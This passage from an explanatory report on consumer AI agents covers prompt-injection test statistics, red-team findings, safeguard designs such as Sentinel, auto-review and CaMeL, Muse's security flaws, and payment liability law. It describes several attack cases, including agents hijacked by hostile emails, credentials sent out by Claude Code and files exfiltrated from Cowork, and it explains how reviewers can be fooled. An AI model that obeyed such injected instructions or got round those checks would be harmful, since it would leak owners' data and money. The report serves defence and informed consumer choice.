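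After 300 trials without a success, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%. For the 12 failed code attacks on OpenClaw, the rule gives 25%, but it is slightly inaccurate for such small numbers, and the exact limit is 22%. For the Opus 5 browser agent's 129 scenarios, the limit is about 2.3%.

Attack emails sent to Dots in the same run weren't independent, because they reached the same Dot in the same mailbox. A cautious reader would therefore use the 100 runs, which give an upper limit of 3% per mailbox, rather than the 16,600 emails, which give a much tighter limit of 0.018%. For the same reason, the 100 chains in the adaptive test are a safer count than its 2,638 attempts. The chains give a limit of 3% per determined attacker, compared with 0.11% per attempt. The true rates could be far lower than any of these limits. The limits also hold only for attacks like those tested, and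 more trials of the same kind wouldn't rule out success with another kind.

### From one agent to ten million

A rate that looks negligible to one owner can still produce many victims. Suppose ten million people use an agent, each receives one hostile message a month, and one message in a thousand works:

10,000,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 10,000 compromised agents a month

A monthly risk of 0.1% is small for each owner, but across 10 million owners it means 10,000 incidents a month for the maker to deal with and 10,000 agents for a criminal to exploit. Even at 0.018%, the tighter limit from the Dots emails, there would be 1,800 incidents a month.

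The number of victims would probably vary a lot from month to month. Ten million agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so a malicious email that works on one may work on a large share of the others. A month with a very large number of victims could follow several months with few.

### How a score can mislead

Developers can train a model to resist attacks that they already know about. A near-perfect score against those attacks shows that the developer has dealt with them, but it is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI's April 2026 GPT-5.5 card for reporting tests only of connectors, and only with known attacks.

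Other scores come from testing a model without the product around it. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without the safeguards in Anthropic's browser agent, a rate far too high for someone who uses that agent with its safeguards on. With the safeguards, the rate was 0.5%, but this may be far too low for someone who runs the same model inside OpenClaw, because the browser agent's safeguards don't necessarily come with the model. The results without safeguards are a better starting point for someone who hosts their own agent.

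Results for GPT-6 Astra also don't cover the cheaper models that now handle some Dots tasks, and cheaper models have sometimes resisted injection less well than expensive ones. That may be improving, as Pogorelec (2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. The September results also describe an older generation of top models, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

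A simple count of successful attacks can hide differences in harm, since a forwarded newsletter and a diverted rent payment each count as one success. It may also miss harm that falls outside the success criterion. If a hostile email gets an agent to give its owner a false summary, a test that counts only unauthorised actions will record a failed attack. A test that ends the same day will miss a planted note that redirects a payment two weeks later.

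Injection scores also leave out the agent's own mistakes. In separate workplace tests, OpenAI used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke errors. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases, even though it had been told when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI made these cases difficult on purpose, so everyday rates should be lower. But for an owner worried about unwanted purchases, this kind of result matters as well as the injection score.

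An attack success rate applies only once an attack has reached the agent, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens to consumers. The number of attacks can matter more than the success rate. An agent that is compromised by 5% of attacks and faces one a year has a 5% chance of being compromised that year. An agent that is compromised by 0.1% of attacks and faces one every day has a 31% chance, if the attempts are independent. A household can't measure how many attacks are coming, but it can reduce the number by giving the agent a separate mailbox whose address few people know.

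### What red teams add

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its maker's permission. They can invent attacks that no benchmark contains, combine several routes, and change plans when the agent does something unexpected. Their work doesn't produce a reliable success rate, because they concentrate on whatever seems weakest. It is more useful for finding out what kinds of attack are possible.

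OpenAI's human testers attacked Dots through email, calendars, shopping and business tasks, using invented data. They posed as coworkers, marketplace sites or other agents. Dots resisted hostile attachments and hidden instructions, and the testers never got Dots to add outsiders to internal meetings or send data from a company address to a Gmail address.

The testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when Dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the selected scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the Dot never to ask permission. Neither of the automated tests had recorded a successful attack, so an owner who saw only their results would have missed these weaknesses.

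Red teams have limited time and know a limited number of tricks, which is one reason companies also run bug bounties, such as Meta's, that pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI launched Dots while it was still working on known vulnerabilities. It judged the remaining risk acceptable because the attacks were often hard to repeat and typically needed a lot of setup, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several services. Owners control the instructions, so they can make such attacks harder by not telling a Dot to act without asking.

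## Checking the safeguards the maker has built in

Even a well-trained model sometimes obeys a hostile email, so an owner also needs to know what would limit the damage. Makers describe their safeguards in launch announcements and engineering posts, where everything tends to sound equally solid. Three questions help to tell strong safeguards from weak ones:

1. **What does it limit?** A safeguard that keeps passwords secret does nothing to stop a mistaken purchase.
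2. **Does it still hold if an attacker fully controls the model?** The assessor assumes that the model does whatever the attacker wants, and then looks at what the surrounding software would still refuse to do.
3. **Who has tested it?** The maker's own tests count for something, but outsiders try things that the designers didn't think of.

Training a model to resist hostile emails no longer helps once an attack has succeeded, but a transfer limit set at the bank still helps.

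### How Muse's safeguards fit together

Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta's engineers assumed someone might be attacking the agent through the data it reads, and tried to limit what a successful attack could do. On each user's virtual machine, the agent therefore runs in a container that Meta calls the runtime cell, along with its tools and the owner's working files. The security services run on the same machine but outside the container. This is because Muse can write its own tools and edit itself, so it could rewrite any safeguard within its reach.

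The container has its own file system and a restricted connection to the network. It also blocks some of the requests that programs normally make to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A program with full administrator rights inside the container has only an unprivileged account's rights outside it.

Passwords and tokens stay in a separate store outside the container. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the agent sends its requests without the real token, and a process called Sentinel swaps it in as each request leaves the machine. Meta (2026) promises the same protection for passwords that the owner types into Muse's browser. For purchases, Stripe's Link service creates a card number that works only once, so thieves can't reuse it if a shop leaks it.

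A separate set of models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "safe" and "suspicious") inspects the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection. Sentinel is the last check. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), it looks for an existing permission that covers the agent's proposed action and prompts the user for approval if it finds none. It helps that the prompt comes from Sentinel rather than the agent, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as a routine errand.

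| Safeguard | What it limits | If an attacker controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| One virtual machine per user | Access to other users' data and Meta's own systems | Holds unless the attacker also finds a way out of the machine |
| Container | Access to the security services on that machine | Holds unless the attacker also finds a flaw in the container or kernel |
| Separate credential store | Theft of passwords and tokens | Holds against theft, but the agent can still use the accounts |
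| Classifiers | The amount of hostile text that gets through | May catch the attack or miss it |
| Sentinel | What the agent can do outside the machine | Stops or questions whatever no permission covers |

Suppose the hostile dental email from earlier gets past the classifiers, and Muse tries to forward the owner's bank messages to a stranger. If the owner gave Muse read-only access to email, Sentinel will find no matching permission and the message shouldn't leave. If the owner chose to approve each email, the outcome depends on whether they read the notification that appears. If the owner chose "always allow" for sending, Sentinel may find a matching permission, attach the genuine token and let the message go.

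Sheasha writes that the agent can't override Sentinel, which is valuable if true. But Sentinel is only as strict as the permissions the owner has granted, so a hijacked agent doesn't need to override it to do something the owner has already allowed. According to Axios, Meta deliberately lets lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a new prompt. Matt Robb's home address reached a stranger under a permission of this kind, even though no hijacking was involved.

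Keeping tokens away from the agent has a similar limit, but it still makes recovery much easier. The owner can cut off a thief who controls only the agent by switching the agent off, but a thief who has copied a token can keep using it from another computer until someone cancels it.

The container, the credential store and Sentinel also shouldn't count as three independent barriers, because they share one machine and one kernel. Suppose an attacker has a 1-in-100 chance of getting past each. If those chances were independent, the attacker would get past all three one time in a million. But if the attacker also has a 1-in-100 chance of finding a kernel flaw that defeats all three at once, the combined protection is no better than one barrier.

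None of these parts protects the owner from Meta. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, the Meta vice president who leads Muse engineering, told Wired that Meta's policies forbid looking inside users' machines but that the company technically could. Meta also promises not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and lets people opt out of having their interactions used to train its models. Owners have to trust Meta to keep these promises.

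At launch, Meta planned a "Confidential VM" for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the owner holds, so that Meta couldn't read its contents. The encryption would do little about prompt injection, because the agent has to read the owner's mail to be useful, and an attacker who controls the agent can read the same mail. Owners may also want to ask how Meta protects the text that leaves the machine for the model to process.

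Meta's staff have used Muse since early 2026. The company ran automated attacks against it and invited security researchers into a private bug bounty before launch. This testing is better evidence on the third question than a promise would be, but a list of testers doesn't show how often attacks succeeded. OpenAI's published results for Dots are more useful in that respect, even though OpenAI ran the tests itself.

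### The safeguards in Dots

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists four main safeguards: a protected workspace for each Dot, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules that let owners set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts.

The workspace is the Dot's own cloud computer. Riley reports that the owner can open it at any time to see what the Dot is doing. Like Muse's virtual machine, it limits what a hijacked agent can reach directly, but the agent can still reach connected apps and any laptop it has permission to work on. Watching the Dot helps with slow tasks, but it won't help much when the Dot works overnight or when a harmful step takes two seconds.

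A secure sign-in protects the password, but once the Dot has signed in to a shop, an attacker who controls the Dot can do whatever the shop allows a signed-in customer to do. That makes the shop's own checks important, such as asking for the card's security code before shipping to a new address.

How well a Custom Rule protects the owner depends on what enforces it. A rule that is only text for the model to read can fail, as Summer Yue's "confirm before acting" did, but a rule can still work after the agent is hijacked if separate software checks each action against it. An owner who never wants a Dot to send email is better off withholding that permission from the email connector.

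According to Riley, a Dot's action must pass a separate check, called *auto-review*, before it can affect the user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can also pause or stop a Dot over a safety concern. Dots also ask the user to approve sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A check outside the agent is much more useful than asking the agent to check itself, since a hijacked agent would approve its own actions.

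How much protection a separate reviewer adds depends on whether the same text can fool both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose an attack fools the agent 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions. If the two fail independently, about 0.17% of attacks get through. If the text that fools the agent also tends to fool the reviewer, the figure could be as high as 1%, the same as with no reviewer. The 17% is roughly the miss rate Anthropic gives for the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which checks for actions that go beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI's reviewer could be better or worse.

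While looking for ways to help, Dots have read-only access, a stricter limit that suits a time when nobody is likely to be watching. But a Dot that reads a hostile email at this stage could still save a false note or suggest a harmful next step, which would take effect later, when the Dot has more freedom. It might also leak private data through any web pages it can open.

OpenAI's automated and human testers have attacked Dots, and the results are given earlier. On 2 November, OpenAI also announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. That exercise covers the company's systems in general. It could help protect people whose Dots run on OpenAI's servers by making a break-in there less likely, but it doesn't test whether auto-review stops a hostile email.

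### What Anthropic learned from containing Claude

Anthropic has been unusually open about safeguards that failed in several of its products, including Claude Code and Cowork. It concludes that a maker should first limit what the agent can reach and only then try to influence how the model behaves. Training and classifiers change what a model tends to do, but it can still do something else. In one of Gray Swan's tests, for example, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts.

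An internal exercise in February 2026 shows why this order matters. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out stored credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences against prompt injection didn't help, because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented this.

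Consumers can make the same mistake by pasting in a "useful prompt" from a website or a friendly message. The agent will treat the stranger's text as the owner's request. Muse's separate credential store should still protect passwords, and so should Cowork's design, which keeps credentials in the computer's password store, outside the agent's virtual machine. Neither would protect emails or files that the agent is allowed to read and send.

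An outside researcher found a different problem in Cowork, where hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's filter blocked connections to unapproved addresses, but Anthropic's own address was approved because Cowork can't work without it. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the user's own session token.

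The lesson applies to any safeguard that checks where data is going, possibly including Sentinel. Approving a destination also approves everything that someone can do there. For example, approving a file-sharing site that the owner uses every day also allows data to be sent to a stranger's account on that site.

Limiting what an agent can access can also reduce approval prompts. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it read files but change only those in the user's project, prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic concluded that fixed limits were better than approval prompts for Cowork, whose users often can't judge technical commands.

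Meta advertises a complete audit trail of Muse's past and planned actions. But Anthropic points out that once hostile text has steered an agent, the log records only a successful, authorised action. An audit trail is still useful for recovery, but only if someone reads it and recognises an action the owner never wanted.

Anthropic also found that the parts it had built itself were the weakest. Its own connection filter failed, while the widely used isolation software held up. This is a reason to look closely at Sentinel and auto-review, which are new and have had little time to be attacked by outsiders. The older software underneath can also have flaws, as Meta's engineers discovered shortly before Muse came out.

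### CaMeL: keeping outside text away from decisions

Muse and Dots let one model read a stranger's email and choose the next action, then try to contain the result. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes a research system called CaMeL that instead uses one model to make the plan and another to read untrusted text.

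Suppose the owner asks CaMeL to send a friend the address of a restaurant mentioned in an email.

1. The planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the restaurant's address, look up the friend in the contacts, and send the address.
2. A second model reads the email. It has no tools and can only fill in the value that the program needs, in this case an address.
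3. Ordinary software runs the program step by step and labels each value with its source and with who may receive it.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a security policy. It might, for example, refuse to send private data to an address that came from a stranger's email, or ask the owner first.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the owner's bank messages, the agent can't carry it out, because the model that reads the email can't use any tools and the program has no step for forwarding bank messages. CaMeL is therefore the closest of these designs to the parameterised query that protects databases. It also does best on the second question, because an attacker who completely controls the model that reads the email still can't choose what the agent does.

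The attacker can still choose what goes in the blank. A hostile email could supply a false restaurant address and send the friend to the wrong place. CaMeL also doesn't stop a hostile document from producing a misleading summary. The labels help when a false value would trigger a sensitive action, such as a payment to a new account, but only if someone has written a suitable policy. A policy of asking the owner every time would bring back approval fatigue.

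CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%, so the gap narrowed as the researchers improved the system.

This drawback could be greater for a personal agent than for one in a benchmark, because people often want the agent to respond to what it reads. A parent might reasonably say "Do whatever the school's email asks", but the planning model can't write the program without the email's contents. The dentist request has a milder version of the same problem, since the plan would have to cover whether the clinic offers a link, wants a phone call or wants a reply. A maker could use a CaMeL-like design for payments and password changes, where the steps are predictable, and accept weaker protection for reading and summarising.

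### Flaws in Muse since August 2026

Muse's record is short, but long enough to compare with its design. The flaws appear here in the order Meta dealt with them or the public learned of them.

*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in late August, shortly before launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let a program escape from a Muse virtual machine and reach the system that runs it or other users' machines. A Meta source and internal documents indicated that at least one flaw could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive Meta databases. Several of the flaws were in the standard Linux virtualisation software that Muse relies on.

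The safeguard meant to keep users apart failed in mature software of the kind that held up for Anthropic. Meta found these flaws before the public could use Muse, so they didn't harm consumers at that point. An internal post described a security push that began on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". As part of its response, Meta restricted which network addresses the agents and the systems running them could reach, which limits the damage if someone finds another way out.

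Koebler's source said managers wanted fixes that wouldn't delay the launch, and described some as "half-baked". The source also said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one anonymous person's view, and Koebler notes that a push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a big release. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. The internal post is firmer evidence than the source's view or Meta's statement, because Meta executives wrote it for their own staff, and it confirms both the escapes and the rush.

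On 21 September, four days after Meta released a Mac version of Muse, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who had worked at NASA and the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in it. Malware already running under the user's account could capture the token that controls the agent, without any special permission from the Mac. Columbus reports that, in a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone.

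Meta fixed the app within a day. Singleton called the flaw a "local privilege escalation" and not a remote exploit, meaning that an attacker would first need to run a program on the victim's Mac. That is correct, and it makes the flaw less serious than one that any web page could use. But although the attack starts on the Mac, the stolen token extended it to the owner's agent and a linked phone. Wardle also pointed out that attackers often trick people into running a malicious command themselves. Criminals have already used fake OpenClaw skills to get infostealers onto Macs.

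An attacker with the token can give the agent instructions as if they came from the owner, without having to break Muse's cloud safeguards. An exposed OpenClaw control page similarly lets a stranger use the agent. Wardle demonstrated the flaw on a test setup without breaking Muse's safeguards, and Columbus describes no attack on a real user.

**25 September.** A researcher reported a vulnerability through Meta's bug bounty program that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files. The flaw became public because The Information had seen an internal incident report, according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, typically used for incidents with significant impact.

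An initial rating can change as investigators learn whether anyone used the flaw, so what the flaw could reach matters more to an owner deciding whether to connect a mailbox. In this case, the barrier between outsiders and a user's machine failed, and the bounty program worked as intended. The Reuters story describes what an attacker could have done and mentions no victim.

Meta also responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning may persuade some people to connect fewer accounts, but it doesn't limit what a hijacked agent can do.

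In October, researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared Muse chats in passive DNS records, which log the internet names that computers have looked up. Some of the chats were sensitive, and Meta suspended the sharing feature (Ofonagoro, 2026, *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links*).

This is the clearest case in Muse's record of exposure that affected real users. The people who made the links presumably meant to show a chat to someone, but probably not to anyone who searched these logs. The discovery doesn't show that anyone misused the chats. The virtual machine, the container and Sentinel were irrelevant because the users had already chosen to share the conversations. The weakness was in how the sharing feature controlled who could find the shared chats.

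*A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a November laboratory test in which the security firm NebuSec reached one user's cloud machine and the credentials stored there, but no other user's machine. NebuSec says the Muse team has since fixed the flaws, but Meta hasn't confirmed this.

Meta's security description is mostly about the protected machine, but the problems with the Mac app and the chat links lay outside it. A consumer reading such a description should also ask about the phone and computer apps, the sharing features and how the owner signs in. Makers change these parts most often after launch, and a new feature can undo a careful design. Someone who doesn't need the desktop app can avoid its flaws by using Muse only on the web or a phone.

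The flaws found in Muse show that the barriers in Meta's design can fail, so an owner shouldn't assume any of them will hold when deciding what to connect. The number of flaws doesn't prove that Muse is less safe than Dots, because it depends partly on how many people looked, as with OpenClaw's advisories.

### What Meta's bug bounty shows

Meta opened its Muse bug bounty to everyone on launch day. The program pays up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, according to Sheasha. Koebler reports that the highest payment is for escaping the virtual machine and reaching Meta's own systems or users beyond Muse.

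The reward amounts show which failures Meta considers most serious. Meta also offers a reward for prompt injection, which shows that it considers such attacks possible. Offering as much as $130,000 for an attack on a single user makes sense because an attack that works on one Muse will often work on others. The program also gives researchers who find a flaw a good reason to report it to Meta instead of selling it.

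A large bounty doesn't show that flaws are rare or hard to find. If no top payment has been reported, security could be strong, but it could also be that few skilled people have tried or that Meta has paid without saying so. A bounty program also doesn't count people who tried and gave up, so its results can't be used to calculate an attack success rate.

A flaw may also be worth more to criminals than to Meta. A hypothetical attack that took $200 from each of 1,000 owners would bring in $200,000, more than Meta's maximum bounty for a prompt injection against one user. Many researchers would still choose the bounty because it is legal and certain, but someone already willing to steal has less reason to report the flaw.

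A bounty is most useful to consumers when the company publishes what it learned. The public learned of the September flaw through a leaked incident report, and of the August escapes through internal posts and an anonymous source. Owners could judge Muse better if Meta regularly published how many valid reports it received, what an attacker could reach through each flaw, how long the fix took and whether anyone had exploited the flaw first. Until then, owners can infer from the bounty that Meta wants to hear about flaws, but not how many remain.

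## Who bears the loss when an agent is misused

An unwanted $500 purchase can cost an agent's owner $500, $50 or nothing, depending on how much of the loss the bank, the shop or someone else must cover. The owner is more likely to get the money back if a thief hijacked the agent than if the agent booked the wrong flight. If the agent leaked private messages, there may be no payment to refund.

### US limits on unauthorised payments

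In the United States, two regulations limit what a customer can lose to an *unauthorised* payment. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes official commentary on both.

Credit cards give the stronger protection. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for a series of unauthorised uses, and nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details on the card, as a thief with a stolen number normally would.

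For bank accounts, the limit depends on how quickly the customer reports the problem, as set out in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

- A customer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50.
- A customer who takes longer owes at most $500.
- A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can lose everything that a thief takes after those 60 days, if the bank shows that a report would have prevented it.

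The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a customer who learns of a theft on Monday and reports it on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes only $150, because the limit for the first two days is $50.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. According to the CFPB, someone who writes their PIN on their debit card has the same protection as anyone else. By the same reasoning, an owner who ran an outdated version of OpenClaw should keep that protection, as long as the payment counts as unauthorised.

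A credit card also lets the owner dispute a charge before paying it, whereas money taken from a bank account is unavailable until the bank returns it. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate before it must provisionally credit the account, and the owner may need the money for rent before then.

### Whether an agent's payment counts as unauthorised

The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers started by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or code. If a customer lets a relative or coworker make transfers and that person exceeds that permission, the customer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised (the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*). Regulation Z has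 a similar rule for credit cards.

Payment lawyers disagree about whether an agent is like that relative, so the question is still open. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin says it is and calls the matter "largely settled": customers who share their credentials with another person or an AI must bear the cost of the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. But Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same regulation.

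The rule's wording supports both sides. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could reply that a customer using a hosted agent gave access to the company that runs it. If the agent is self-hosted, the bank could argue that it is only a tool, so the customer made the payment.

Neither argument fits well when a thief has taken control of the agent. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a customer who gives a payment provider debit card details to set up a mobile wallet, and a fraudster who then hacks the customer's phone and pays from the wallet. The CFPB treats that payment as unauthorised even though the customer shared the card details willingly. A thief who steals the token that controls a Muse account, or gets in through an exposed OpenClaw control page, is in much the same position as the fraudster.

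Prompt injection is a harder case because the thief never enters the owner's phone or account, and the agent pays using access the owner gave it. The owner can still argue that the thief started the payment, had no authority and got the benefit through fraud. That seems the better reading, but the FAQs are guidance from 2021 and don't mention AI agents, so a refund isn't certain.

Banks have meanwhile tried to settle the question themselves by restricting agents. In October 2026, four of the largest US banks were turning away customers' agents that tried to log in. Outside agents could see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is liable for payments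 that AI authorises. Banks also have a commercial reason for caution. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

In November, Citi changed its online terms to treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). PNC and Citizens made similar changes, and Wells Fargo's took effect on 24 November.

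Such terms may protect banks less than they appear to. According to the CFPB, no agreement can make a customer owe more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, although a bank can point to the terms as evidence that the customer authorised the agent. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

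An owner who stops using an agent should tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent. Removing a connector doesn't notify the bank, and under the rule for relatives and coworkers, owners remain fully liable until they notify the bank.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

When an agent makes a payment by mistake, the owner usually bears the loss, at least at first. If the agent counts as someone with permission to pay, the payment is still authorised even when the agent goes beyond its instructions. If it counts as the owner's tool, the purchase is treated as the owner's own.

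Credit cards again give consumers more ways to get a refund. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, and Goodwin notes that the shop, not the bank, usually bears that loss. If the shop won't resolve the complaint, the cardholder can also take it to the card issuer, but only for the amount still unpaid when they first complain. Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include disappointing goods, though a bank may offer to dispute a debit card purchase under the card network's own rules.

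These rights work poorly when the shop did exactly what the agent asked. In an example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the traveller's stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The airline sold a real ticket as described, so the traveller has a better argument against the agent's provider, namely that a usable connection was an obvious condition. The outcome would depend on what the traveller said, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Few people would pursue that claim far over a $300 ticket, so the refund policy may matter more than the law.

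### The rules in the EU and UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. The limit under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 is £35. In both places, a customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount, and giving an agent the password to a bank account might count as gross negligence. Under US rules, negligence does not affect the customer's liability.

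European customers have stronger protection before a payment goes through. Banks must usually ask for two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and for online payments each approval covers only a specific amount and payee. A hijacked agent can't easily supply the fingerprint, but small payments and trusted payees can be exempt, so the check won't stop every unauthorized payment.

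The UK also makes banks refund up to £85,000 in many cases where fraudsters trick a customer into sending a transfer. That rule is meant for cases where a person is deceived, and it is unclear how it applies when only the agent was.

The most useful European rule for an agent's mistakes is the right to cancel an online purchase, rather than any banking rule. Consumers in the EU and UK can generally do this within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent orders the wrong keyboard, the consumer can return it, but the right doesn't cover flights, hotel bookings for fixed dates or custom-made goods.

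### Payment methods made for agents

In September 2026 a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Several newer payment methods address that problem, and a few also help with bad purchases.

Muse's one-time card numbers come from Stripe's Link. Meta says Link also provides free coverage for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. According to the payments company Chargeflow, Stripe and OpenAI maintain a checkout system with a Shared Payment Token, which passes payment credentials without exposing them. Under Visa's rules, companies that let agents pay must register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, a post on Evotek's technology blog, says American Express has promised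 to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents. Cardholders should confirm this with American Express before relying on it.

| Method | Loss it limits | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One-time card number | Later charges by anyone who copies it | The first purchase |
| Shared Payment Token | Theft of the card details | A purchase the agent makes by mistake or for an attacker |
| Link's purchase protection | Damaged goods and some unwanted ones | Purchases that aren't eligible |
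| Visa's rules for agent providers | Purchases outside the recorded instruction | Bad purchases that a vague instruction allows |
| American Express's reported cover | Mistakes by registered agents | Mistakes by any other agent |
| Separate card with a low limit | Anything above the limit | Anything below it |

The card networks' rules still have gaps. They distinguish between payments that a customer starts and payments that a shop starts under an earlier agreement. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* points out that a purchase an agent makes days after the customer instructs it, from a shop it chose itself, may fit neither category, because the customer isn't there to prove who they are and may never have dealt with the shop. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says that in disputes that go beyond simple fraud, it is largely unresolved whether the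 shop, the card issuer or the agent's provider should pay.

Proof is also difficult because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. An owner who asks an agent to make a large purchase should therefore write down the maximum price and the essential conditions, and keep a copy outside the agent. "Under $400, refundable, at least two hours between flights" is much easier to enforce than "find me a good flight".

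### What the makers accept responsibility for

OpenClaw's users have almost no claim against its developers, who supply the software under an open-source licence "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and disclaim liability for damages. Such terms are normal for free software, but many owners of personal agents had never before relied on them for software that could spend their money.

OpenAI, which makes Dots, has far more money, but its contract limits what a customer can recover. Its general US terms of December 2024 also offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240, even if a Dot had caused a $5,000 loss. The terms also required individual arbitration for most disputes, which makes it hard for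 customers with small losses to sue together. The current terms may differ.

Meta promises that Muse checks with its owner before sensitive actions such as making a purchase. If Muse skipped that check, the promise would help the owner in a dispute, but it doesn't commit Meta to repaying the money. Owners can check Muse's terms for any cap on damages. If a cap were based on fees paid, the many people who use Muse for free could recover very little.

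### Product and consumer protection law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including cloud software, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms, so a $100 cap wouldn't hold against such a claim.

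The directive covers only injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of private data. A family could have a claim if a defect in an agent wiped out their photo library. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself, so the directive doesn't cover the mistaken flight or the leaked messages. It also exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw. For Dots, which opened to users in the European Economic Area on 2 December, a court might first have to decide whether the faulty version reached the market before or after the cutoff.

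The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent losses rather than compensate for them. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software within its scope have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. They must also inform affected users. Most of the other duties, including secure design and security updates, start on 11 December 2027. The act covers products and the remote services they depend on, so an agent's phone or desktop app is more clearly covered than a service that people use only through a website. The organisations behind open-source projects have lighter duties.

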